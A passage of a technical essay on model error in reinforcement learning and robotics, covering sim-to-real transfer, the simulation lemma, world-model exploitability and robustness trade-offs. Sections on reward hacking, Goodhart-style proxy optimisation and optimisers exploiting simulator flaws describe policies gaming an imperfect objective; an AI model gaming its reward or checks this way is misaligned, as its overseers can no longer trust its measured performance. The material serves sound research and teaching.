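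Agents also spent 50 simulations on making each robot as light as possible and another 50 on making it as fast as possible. The typical light version weighed 52–70% of the original, depending on the agent, and the typical fast version took 22–58% of the time. Removing all the weight that the simulator treats as unnecessary reduces the margin for error, so building these robots would have been a better test, but nobody did. They would not necessarily have failed more often. Among the designs that the researchers did build, those that transferred to reality tended to have fewer pieces, perhaps because fewer joints could come apart.

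Building only the designs that pass in simulation can also make the simulator look more optimistic than it is. The researchers normally did this, so they could discover errors in a design's favour but not errors against it. As with the optimizer's curse, favourable errors are then too common in the sample. Four robots were exceptions to this selection, and each attempted all ten easy obstacles in reality, including those it had failed in simulation. Together they succeeded 19 times out of 40 both in simulation and in reality, and two of them crossed one more obstacle in reality than in simulation. The real test was more lenient, since one good try was enough, but the simulator evidently made errors against the robots too.

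### Training one policy in many simulators

Developers can train a policy to tolerate a simulator's errors instead of correcting the simulator. In domain randomisation, they train the policy in many simulations with randomly varied parameters. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) made the method famous with a robot hand at the AI company OpenAI. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took longer than 80 seconds to reach a target or completed 50 turns.

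The simulator was crude. It turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls them with tendons, and it treated all surfaces as rigid. The researchers first calibrated it, then varied it around the calibrated values. For each simulated attempt they drew new physical properties:

- the block's dimensions, within 5%
- the masses of the block and the hand's parts, within 50%
- surface friction, within 30%
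- the damping of the joints, from 0.3 to 3 times its usual value
- the strength of the motors, from 0.75 to 1.5 times its usual value
- the limits of the joints' movement, and the strength and direction of gravity, by small amounts

The researchers also added noise to the sensor readings, and used delays, loose gearing and small random pushes to imitate effects that the simulator lacked. To find out which of these mattered, they trained five policies and ran each ten times on the real hand.

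| Training | Median turns | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 | 18.8 |
| Without sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Without varied physical properties | 2 | 3.5 |
| Without delays, loose gearing and pushes | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomisation | 0 | 1.1 |

With all the randomisations, individual runs ranged from 1 to 50 turns, so the difference between the first two rows may be due to chance. The other differences are too large for chance to explain. The policy needed practice with effects that no setting of the physical properties would produce, as well as with variation in those properties.

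This robustness required much more training. A policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience with randomisation to reach the same level in simulation that it reached in about 3 years without it. On OpenAI's computers, that meant 50 hours of training instead of 1.5.

Even with all the randomisations, the policy did worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50 turns. Sometimes the block's edge caught in a screw hole that the simulator left out. The researchers also trained a policy with one wrist joint locked, because the hand often dropped the block while turning that joint. Locking it made almost no difference to the score in simulation, but on the real hand the median rose from 13 turns to 28.5. The two sets of real runs were done at different times, so the condition of the hand may account for part of the difference. Still, a designer who looked only at simulated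 scores would have had little reason to lock the joint.

### An average over simulators

Let p be the distribution from which the developers draw their simulators, and V(π, *m*) again the value of policy π in simulator *m*. Domain randomisation looks for

max over π of [ average over *m* drawn from p of V(π, *m*) ],

whereas robust optimisation puts the worst *m* in place of the average. Suppose that 5% of the simulators have an icy floor. A brisk gait earns 100 on ordinary floors and 0 on ice, and a careful one earns 80 on both. The brisk gait averages 95, so randomisation selects it, while maximin selects the careful one. If the real floor is icy, the brisk robot falls every time.

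If the developers had made more than 20% of the floors icy, instead of 5%, the careful gait would have had the higher average. Benjamin Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post about his course on feedback and learning, asks what it means to sample a coefficient of friction, and which distribution would be right. A single floor has some particular friction, and the developers' 5% need not reflect anything in the world. He adds that varying errors independently can make a system look stable when some combination of errors would destabilise it. A robot might cope with most heavy loads and most slippery floors but fall when it carries a heavy load across a slippery floor.

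Training a policy over a range of simulated conditions does not optimise it for conditions outside that range. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, trained a policy for a two-legged robot in simulation, with added loads of up to 3 kg and friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.2. The real 19 kg robot then failed all five trials carrying 15 kg and all five on oiled plastic.

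As a remedy, the researchers also trained a policy on a wider range of conditions, with loads of up to 20 kg and friction as low as 0.05, and tested it in a second simulator. To stay stable in all these conditions, the robot crouched deeply and walked on its knees, which the researchers counted as a failure because it was supposed to walk upright. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) describes a similar problem with perception in experiments where varying the simulated camera's position helped transfer, but varying it too much could prevent success.

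Widening the ranges gradually may avoid some of this. In its later work on a robot hand that solves a Rubik's Cube, OpenAI started with narrow ranges and widened them automatically as the policy learned to cope. On a block-flipping task, policies trained this way at first did worse on the real hand than policies trained with ranges set by people, but eventually did about twice as well.

### Measuring the real robot

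The alternative is system identification, in which engineers estimate the robot's physical parameters from measurements and put them into the simulator. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum, with a second simulator with hidden parameters standing in for reality. The pendulum's true mass was 2.0 and its length 1.5, but the nominal model set both to 1.0. The researchers estimated the true values by applying random torques, recording noisy measurements and finding the mass and length that fitted best. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

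| Parameters used in training | Score in the hidden system |
|---|---|
| Nominal values | −771 |
| Varied by up to 50% around the nominal values | −764 |
| Varied from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| Estimated from 5 measured runs | about −420 |
| Estimated from 10 measured runs | −344 |
| Estimated from 50 measured runs | −337 |

In the second row, the mass never exceeds 1.5 in training, so the true mass is outside the training range. In the third row, the true mass is inside the range, but the score is barely better, and the difference could be due to chance. A single policy for every pendulum in the range was mediocre for this one. Estimating the parameters from ten measured runs improved the score by 427 points. Varying the parameters by up to 50% around those estimates lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

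This setting favours measurement over randomisation because the training simulator used exactly the right equations and only two numbers, mass and length, were unknown. On a real robot, no choice of mass and length can reproduce a delay or a loose gear, and Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful there. They also mention that the policies trained over wide ranges may have needed more training.

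Measurement can mislead too, especially if a controller is running at the time. Engineers rarely switch off an expensive robot's built-in controllers, and Recht points out that this can make its parameters impossible to recover. Suppose a robot's deviation *x* from its target follows

next *x* = a*x* + b*u*,

and the controller always applies *u* = −0.5*x*. The engineer sees *x* halve at every step. This fits a = 1 and b = 1, but it fits a = 2 and b = 3 equally well, because 2 − 1.5 is also 0.5. If she assumes the first pair, the best new policy is *u* = −*x*, which removes the deviation in one step. If the second pair is true, that policy turns *x* into −*x* at every step, and the robot swings back and forth for ever. More data from the old controller would not reveal the difference.

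She can separate the two pairs by adding commands that don't depend on *x*. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a system for skilled robot hands, drives each joint with a family of sine waves and adjusts the joint's simulated stiffness and damping until the simulated response matches the real one. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) chooses test movements so that each parameter affects the result differently. The method improved both the parameter estimates and the transfer of policies for a simulated robot dog, humanoid and small drone.

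### Policies that adapt during use

A policy with memory can infer some physical properties as it acts. If the block moves less than expected when a finger pushes it, the block is probably heavy, and the policy can push harder next time. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their policy a memory for this reason. After five seconds of simulated play, they could predict from its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average with 80% accuracy. On the real hand, policies with memory achieved a median of 13 turns, compared with 3.5 and 3 for two versions without it. In simulation without randomisation, memory made no difference, which suggests that the policy was using it to adapt to varied conditions.

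Dai and colleagues compared several of these approaches on their walking robot, again using a second simulator in place of reality. The online adaptation method they tested, rapid motor adaptation, infers conditions such as load and friction from recent sensor readings. Their own method collects about 30 minutes of data in the new conditions, uses the data to correct a learned simulator, and trains the policy further in that simulator.

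| Method | Success with a 15 kg load | Success on a slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomisation with online adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| Identified parameters | 96% | 0% |
| Corrected learned simulator | 97% | 99% |

Identification worked well for the load, but on the slippery floor it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. The resulting policy was worse than one trained with narrow randomisation and no measurements. Online adaptation did well on the slippery floor but was less dependable under the load, where its success rate varied by 26 points between training runs. On the real robot, the researchers tested only their own method and the narrow policy. Their method succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. These few trials are good evidence that the method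 helps, but they don't show that it beats the other three methods on hardware.

An adaptive policy can also fail before it has adapted to what has changed. The 2018 hand sometimes dropped the block soon after starting, and its developers suspected that its estimate of the conditions was wrong. *TAM* (2026) adds that such a policy learns to adapt during training, so its adaptation depends on the range of conditions it trained in. The *TAM* method instead uses a separate module to correct the motor torques, so that the real robot moves more like the simulated one whichever policy controls it.

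Measurement is therefore the better choice when the simulator includes the unknown quantity and the data can determine its value, as with a fixed load. Adaptation is better when conditions change during use or are hard to measure beforehand, if training covered similar conditions. Developers often combine methods. *AdaDexTrack* measures the robot's own joints but varies the mass and friction of the objects it handles over a wide range, because every object is different. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise describes using calibration to reduce the uncertainty that measurements can resolve and randomisation to cover the rest.

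### Why walking transfers more easily than hammering

The robotics company Figure said that its humanoid, after learning to walk entirely in simulation, could walk in the real world "with no tweaks or changes". Trial and error in simulation worked much less well for teaching a robot to hammer a nail. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, explaining the difference: "the floor doesn't do anything." The floor stays still when the robot steps on it, so the simulator mainly has to model the robot accurately.

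When a robot swings a hammer, the hammer moves in its hand. This motion depends on the friction and pressure at each point of the grip, which change as the fingers shift. If a 30 cm hammer turns 3 degrees more than the simulator predicts, its head lands about 1.6 cm to one side, which is enough to miss a nail. The blow is over before the robot can react, whereas a walking robot that misplaces its foot by the same distance can usually correct its balance with the next step.

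This is a difference of degree. Dai and colleagues' original walking policy failed on an oily floor, so even a floor that stays still can cause failures if the simulation gets its friction wrong. Conversely, the 2018 hand did learn to handle a block in simulation, though it needed extensive randomisation and still performed much worse in reality than in simulation. The block was rigid and its shape was easy to describe. Ropes, balloons and half-full glasses change shape or slosh as the hand moves them, and nobody can yet simulate them accurately enough to train a robot on them.

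For such tasks, developers rely more on demonstrations, in which people steer a robot or perform the task themselves. Simulated data can still supplement these demonstrations. *Physical AI* reports a study of a robot arm and a humanoid in which combining the two improved real-world performance by an average of 38%. In another study, on pushing objects, simulated data made the success rate two to seven times as high when real data were scarce, but adding more simulated data stopped helping unless the amount of real data also grew.

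### How accurate a simulator has to be

Greater accuracy takes more computing time, but Recht says no one knows how much accuracy developers need. He describes a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model worked as well as a more detailed one. The simple model was kinematic, meaning it calculated the car's path from its speed and steering without considering the forces on it.

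Feedback is the main reason a crude model can be enough. Suppose a model is wrong by 2% about how far a car travels. At 20 metres a second, a controller that measures the car's position every tenth of a second has to correct an error of 4 cm each time. Without measurements, the error would reach 20 metres after 50 seconds. The RoboBuilder robots had no sensors, so their errors could build up in the same way, though over much shorter distances. If they had been able to measure their positions, an equally accurate simulator might have been good enough for more than 66% of designs.

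But feedback can also magnify a small error. In Doyle's example, two plants whose actuators differ by 6% respond almost identically to the same command, yet the LQG controller with q = σ = 1 stabilises only one of them. Recht concludes that a model has to be perfect in exactly the right places, and that we usually can't know in advance where those are.

In practice, developers find a simulator's errors by running the robot and seeing what goes wrong. They then add the missing effect to the simulator and train again. This is how the RoboBuilder simulator came to include battery boxes that fall off. The method works well for small plastic robots, which can fail 44 times without hurting anyone, but it corrects only errors that have already caused a failure.

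## When model error reverses which policy is better

A wrong model does no harm if it still ranks the policies correctly. A simulator that overstates every robot's speed by 20% still ranks the fastest robot first. Errors become a problem when they favour some policies over others. For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, general results limit how far a model error can move the value of any one policy and describe when it can change the ranking.

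### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, needed such a limit for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment. The algorithm treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough, and it plans with a model of the known states. To set that threshold, Kearns and Singh worked out how accurate the estimated transition probabilities must be for the planned values to be close to the real ones. Their result became known as the simulation lemma.

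Suppose that two models *m* and *m*′ have the same rewards, all between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event after a single action, and let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). In its usual form, the lemma then states that for every policy π

|V(π, *m*) − V(π, *m*′)| ≤ δh(h − 1).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced this with the smallest bound possible. Their proof follows the share of probability on which the two models agree. After one step they agree on at least 1 − δ of it. Wherever they agree about the present state, they also agree on at least 1 − δ of what follows, so after *t* steps they still agree on at least (1 − δ)*ᵗ*. The expected rewards at step *t* can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)*ᵗ*. Adding up these differences, with discounting, gives the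 tight bound, which we can call D:

D = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

The older bound adds δ to the difference at every step. With δ = 0.01, this gives a difference of 100% after 100 steps, when the true maximum is 63%, and 200% after 200 steps, which is impossible. The table compares the two bounds for an effective horizon of 100, where no policy can earn more than 100.

| Model error δ | Older bound | Tight bound D |
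|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

For small errors the bounds nearly coincide, and both grow with the square of the horizon, like the model-error term in MBPO's guarantee.

A machine that earns 1 at every step and never fails reaches the tight bound. With γ = 0.99, it is worth 100. If the model gives it a 1% chance of failing for good at each step, its modelled value is 50.3. Discounting at 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance at each step that everything ends, so the false failure rate almost doubles the chance of ending and almost halves the value.

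The lemma also limits the loss from optimising in the wrong model. Let π\* be the best policy in reality and π̂ the best one in the model. Then

true value of π\* ≤ modelled value of π\* + D ≤ modelled value of π̂ + D ≤ true value of π̂ + 2D.

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest modelled value, so regret is at most 2D. The factor of two appears because the model can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one. Suppose the planner must choose between two machines, and the model's failure rate for each is wrong by one percentage point.

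| Machine | True failure rate | True value | Modelled failure rate | Modelled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 100 | 1% | 50.3 |
| Y | 1.99% | 33.7 | 0.99% | 50.5 |

The planner picks Y and loses 66.3, two thirds of what X would have earned.

A planner can also use the lemma to check the model's ranking of two policies. If their modelled values differ by more than 2D, the model must have ranked them correctly. In the example, the modelled values differ by only 0.25 and 2D is 99.5, so the planner has no grounds for confidence in Y.

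### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the ranking itself the subject. It calls two models exploitable, for a given reward and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

V(π, *m*) > V(π′, *m*) and V(π′, *m*′) > V(π, *m*′).

Machines X and Y are such a pair. Even an accurate model can reverse a ranking. An inaccurate model can also preserve one, as it does in one of the paper's examples, which has three states and γ = 0.9. The second model mixes the first model's transitions with 30% pure chance, which makes δ equal to 0.14, but both models rank every policy in the family that the example considers the same way.

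The main theorem shows that such agreement is exceptional. On any rich set of policies, two models reverse the order of some two policies unless at least one model is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or the models are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies alike. A set is rich if it contains at least one policy whose action probabilities the planner can all adjust slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. The set of all randomised policies is rich, but a list of ten robot designs isn't.

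### The gradient argument

Suppose a delivery robot's policy has two settings, its probabilities of taking a short cut at two junctions. Near the current policy, raising the first setting by a small amount *s* adds 2*s* to the modelled value and *s* to the true value. Raising the second by *s* adds *s* to the modelled value and 2*s* to the true value. The gradient of the modelled value is therefore (2, 1), and the gradient of the true value is (1, 2).

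Raising the first setting by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 increases the modelled value by 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. The true value falls by 0.01, so the new policy is worse even though its modelled value is higher.

The same construction works whenever the two gradients point in different directions, because some change to the policy then raises its value in one model and lowers it in the other. If the gradients always point the same way, the two values rise and fall together and the models rank all policies in the same order, a case the theorem has already excluded.

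Two models that agree throughout a small region of policies also agree everywhere else. The paper proves this by showing that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. For such functions, a relationship that holds throughout a small region holds everywhere.

The theorem shows that, on a rich set of policies, two models that do not rank all policies alike must rank some pair in opposite orders. This is a more modest result than it may sound, because the models could otherwise disagree only where one ties two policies that the other separates. A slight change to one of the tied policies can usually break the tie in the wrong direction while leaving the other model's preference as it was.

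Reversals can occur even among the good policies that a sensible training method would produce. The theorem applies to the set of policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, however small that distance. Value changes smoothly with the action probabilities, so a policy strictly inside this set has neighbours in every direction that are also inside it, which is all the gradient argument requires. The theorem also applies to the set of policies that choose one action almost all the time.

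A reversal between near-optimal policies matters most if "near-optimal" means near-optimal in the model. Two policies within 0.1 of the best modelled value have modelled values at most 0.1 apart, but their true values can differ by much more, as they do for X and Y. If "near-optimal" instead means within 0.1 of the best true value, choosing the worse of two such policies loses at most 0.1 in true value.

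### A safe horizon

The gradient argument works with arbitrarily small steps, so it doesn't show how large a reversal is. A model that wrongly ranks a policy worth 99.999 above one worth 100 is exploitable by the definition, though the difference is too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance, ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the policies' values differ by more than ε under each model.

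For such a pair, the two preferences add up to more than 2ε. But their sum is also the models' disagreement about π plus their disagreement about π′, and by the simulation lemma each disagreement is at most D. So if D is no larger than ε, no such pair exists. Setting D equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives a quadratic equation, whose positive root is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

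The safe horizon H is the longest effective horizon at which a model error of δ cannot produce a reversal larger than ε, for any set of policies. In the paper's worst case, one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent can choose between two actions there. In one model, the first action is safe and the second has a probability δ of leaving that state permanently. In the other model, the actions swap roles. At any effective horizon beyond H, switching between these two models produces a reversal larger than ε.

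With ε = 1, the largest reward a single step can bring, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. A tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the highest possible value at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at 101, so a fixed tolerance gets stricter as the horizon grows. In the last column, the tolerance is instead 10% of the highest possible value.

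| Model error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = 10% of the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

Estimating probabilities this accurately takes a lot of data. If an action has two results that are about equally likely, the estimated probability of each has a standard error of 0.01 after 2,500 trials and 0.0001 after 25 million. With ε = 1, planning about ten times as far ahead therefore takes 10,000 times as much data for every action in every state.

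Staying within the safe horizon doesn't guarantee a loss below ε, because the definition of a reversal requires a large gap between the two policies in both the model and the world. Choosing Y over X loses 66.3, but Y is only 0.25 better in the model, so the pair counts as a reversal of no more than 0.25. The earlier bound of 2D on the loss still holds, and within the safe horizon it is at most 2ε.

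### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

A planner usually can't choose how far into the future rewards matter, but she can plan as though they mattered for less time. This protects her from errors that build up over many steps, but it may make her policy short-sighted. In the earlier example, she earns 0.5 a step on the near bank and 1 a step on the far bank. If the bridge took 20 steps to cross instead of two, crossing would be worth 82 and staying 50 with γ = 0.99. If she planned with a horizon of 11, staying would look better, and she would give up 32 even if her model of the bridge were perfect.

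Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed this trade-off. Let T be the effective horizon that counts for the result and h a shorter one used for planning. The rewards are known, and the planner estimates the transitions from *n* samples of each action in each state. With high probability,

loss ≤ (T − h) + 2h²*e*.

The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning. In the second, *e* measures the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* and grows slowly with the number of candidate policies. With T = 100 and *e* held at 0.01, planning over the full horizon gives a bound of 200, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is smallest at h = 25, where it is 87.5. That is still very loose, but the best h rises with more data, as it should, reaching 100 with 16 times as much.

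A shorter horizon also reduces the number of policies the planner might choose. Jiang and colleagues count the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transitions. When only the immediate reward counts, there is just one, which takes the action with the highest reward in each state. The count never falls as the horizon lengthens, and for ten states and two actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The optimizer's curse applies because the planner picks the candidate with the highest estimated value. A shorter horizon weakens the curse by leaving fewer candidates to overestimate. Statisticians limit the complexity of a model for the same reason.

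The experiments used 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. Jiang and colleagues estimated each MDP from between 5 and 50 short runs, then planned with a range of discount factors. As the planning horizon grew, the loss first fell and then rose. The best discount factor increased with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65. That is an effective horizon of under three steps, although the policies were judged over an effective horizon of 100. Real tasks may not allow such a short horizon, because a choice can matter many steps later. In these random MDPs, each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effect of a single choice probably fades within a few steps and a short-sighted planner misses little.

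An intermediate planning depth also did best in a harder test, where the planner had an accurate model of an exploration task but could sample only a limited number of simulated futures from the current state. The best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

To choose the horizon, Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation, in which the planner fits a model to part of the data and scores the resulting policy in a model fitted to the rest. In their tests, this came close to the best fixed horizon at every sample size. But like the split data in the refugee-placement study, it cannot detect a wrong form that both models share. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead varies the horizon from state to state. Its method learns how quickly the model's errors build up around each state and plans further ahead where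 they build up slowly.

### Reward hacking and model exploitation

Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in almost the same words in 2022. Two rewards are hackable if, in one fixed environment, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on a rich set of policies, any two non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent are hackable.

The proof for wrong rewards doesn't carry over to wrong transitions. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles every value. But it isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because the probabilities of successive steps multiply, as in the earlier plan that needed ten successes in a row. Transition probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to one, while rewards can be any numbers. The gradient argument avoids both difficulties because it relies only on values changing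 smoothly with the policy, and it gives the theorem about rewards as a special case.

Every case of exploitation can be described as reward hacking. Suppose that π is better in reality and π′ is better in the model. Run both policies in the real environment and count how often each takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. Then define a new reward as the count for π′ minus the count for π. This reward is positive for whatever π′ does more often and negative for whatever π does more often, so π′ scores higher under it, while π scores higher under the original reward. But the construction covers only that one pair. It doesn't produce a single wrong reward that ranks every policy as the wrong model does, so the planner can't use it to turn a transition problem into a reward problem and solve it there.

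An error in the reward can't always be reproduced by an error in the transitions. Suppose an agent earns 1 for pressing a red button, whatever state it is in, but a mistaken reward function rewards pressing a green one instead. This mistake changes which button is better to press. No error in the transitions could do this, because the reward for pressing either button doesn't depend on what happens next.

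The two problems also differ when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. For rewards, except in one degenerate case, there is always a second reward that ranks the list differently without reversing any pair, for instance by creating a tie. Transitions come with no such guarantee, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* presents as a drawback. In its counterexample, however, one policy earns 1 at every step, another earns nothing and a third always earns something in between, whatever the transitions. The guarantee fails there because every model ranks the three policies the same way, so none can mislead the planner.

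### Stopping the search early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens during optimisation when the reward is wrong but the transitions are right. It represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these discounted counts weighted by the rewards, and the possible counts fill a region with flat sides. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, with its solution at a corner of that region.

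Suppose the region is a square, with *x* and *y* each between 0 and 1. The reward being optimised, called the proxy, is 2*x* + *y*, and the true reward is 2*x* − *y*. A search that starts in the middle and follows the steepest path for the proxy goes through these points.

| Point | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the side (1, 0.75) | 2.75 | 1.25 |
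| Ends at the corner (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |

Inside the square, the search moves in the direction of the proxy. This is 53 degrees from the direction of the true reward, so both rewards rise. At the side of the square, *x* can't rise any further, so the search raises only *y*, which improves the proxy but lowers the true reward.

In larger problems, the path turns each time it meets another side of the region, and each turn takes it further from the proxy's own direction. The proxy therefore gains less for each unit of distance, and the risk that the true reward is falling goes up. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. If the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, she should stop as soon as

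proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy).

If the proxy reward rises more slowly than this threshold, continuing the search would lower at least one reward within the angle θ. In the square, the proxy has length √5, or 2.24, and θ is 53 degrees, so the threshold is 1.79. The proxy reward rises by 2.24 per unit of distance in the interior but by only 1 along the side, so the rule stops the search at the side, where the true reward is 1.25.

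Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds, trees and random MDPs. They drew pairs of random rewards and blended them to create proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Because the rule is designed for the worst case, it also stops the search when the true reward would have kept rising. If the true reward in the square were 2*x* + 2*y*, stopping at the side would earn 3.5 instead of 4.

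A reader who had not yet read the paper commented on the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, doubting that the geometry is the full explanation because randomly chosen rewards in many dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle apart. Designers don't choose rewards at random. The blending partly addresses this objection because it includes proxies close to the true reward, but the 19.3% figure depends on how the experiments generated their rewards and doesn't estimate how often real projects go wrong.

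### Stopping early when the transitions are wrong

The guarantee doesn't extend to model error, because it compares two rewards on one region of possible counts. Wrong transitions change the counts themselves, so the same policy corresponds to one point in the model's region and another in the real one, and there is no single angle θ for the designer to know.

A small step along the model's gradient still improves both the modelled and true values as long as their gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. If the gradients start close together and drift apart during training, stopping early will help. A designer could detect the drift by testing intermediate policies in the real environment, and then keep the best one.

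She can't rely on the stopping rule's warning sign, a slowdown in the rate of improvement. In the bridge example, the payoff equals the load up to a limit, which is nominally 10 but actually 9.9. The nominal payoff rises at the same rate all the way to 10, so the rate would give no warning before the bridge collapsed. Search length may not be a useful warning either, since longer searches did not do clearly worse in the RoboBuilder study.

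Planning over a shorter horizon has better support, because Jiang and colleagues tested it on wrong transitions. The two remedies may be related, because Karwowski and colleagues also found that true reward fell less for short-sighted agents.

### What the theorems leave open

All these results assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes a walking robot. They also assume that the agent can see the state, which excludes the controller in Doyle's example. The theorems compare two fixed models, so they don't directly cover a central bank whose economy changes with its policy.

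The bounds describe the worst case, which can be far from the typical case. In the paper's three-state example, where no policy can earn more than 10, the largest real reversals for two exploitable pairs were well below the bound.

| Model error δ | Largest reversal found | Largest reversal the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The model with the larger error produced the smaller reversal. An exact version of the simulation lemma, given in Jamieson's lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning, helps explain why. In this version, the error in a policy's value is a sum over states. Each state contributes the number of times the policy visits it in the model, multiplied by how much the wrong transitions change the expected value of the next state. A large error in one state therefore does no harm if the policy never visits that state, or if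 the states that the model confuses are equally valuable. Neither condition affects δ, which is the worst error anywhere, so one badly modelled part of the environment is enough to make the safe horizon very short.

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but an optimiser may never come across it. At the two junctions, the reversal required raising one setting while lowering the other. A search that follows the model's steepest slope would raise both, the first twice as fast as the second. It would gain 4 units in reality for every 5 it gained in the model, so the reversal would do no damage. In the Doom simulator, by contrast, the search did find movements that worked only in the simulation.

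## What robustness costs in average performance

Robustness reduced performance only slightly for most of the linear programs but greatly for the antenna. Whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how the planner weighs her average result over the environments she might face against her result in the worst of them.

### Three plans for three winters

A delivery firm has to choose a plan before it knows whether the winter will be mild, normal or severe. The profits below are invented, and the three winters are equally likely.

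| Plan | Mild | Normal | Severe | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 80 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 45 |
| Mixed | 70 | 60 | 35 | 55 | 35 | 30 |
| Cautious | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 |

The fast plan has the best average, the cautious plan has the best worst case, and the mixed plan has the smallest maximum regret. The cautious plan's largest regret is 55, because in a mild winter the firm could have earned 100 instead of 45.

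All three plans lie on the frontier between average and worst-case performance, which means that no other plan improves on one measure without doing worse on the other. Moving from the fast plan to the mixed one costs 5 on average and adds 35 to the worst case. Moving on to the cautious plan costs another 10 and adds only 10. If the firm maximises

(1 − w) × average + w × worst case,

it picks the fast plan when w is below 1/8, the mixed plan when w is between 1/8 and 1/2, and the cautious plan above that.

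An average over environments needs probabilities, which researchers rarely have. Experiments therefore usually report performance in the nominal environment instead.

### Features that an opponent can reverse

Much of the debate about this trade-off concerns image classifiers, which are simple policies whose action is to choose a label. The uncertainty set here contains every image an opponent could produce by changing the original slightly. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a case in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

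Suppose each item has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also 900 weak features, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 0.033. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

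An opponent who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label. The same classifier is then right 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the opponent.

Combining the features doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of unaltered items. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of items, so the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of those and must follow the weak features in the rest. When the opponent reverses the weak features of an item whose strong feature is right, the item looks identical to an unaltered one with the opposite label and a wrong strong feature. The classifier therefore follows the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases too, and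 gets them wrong. Its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

More data or better training would not help, because the features that predict best on average are exactly the ones the opponent can reverse.

### Whether real images force the same choice

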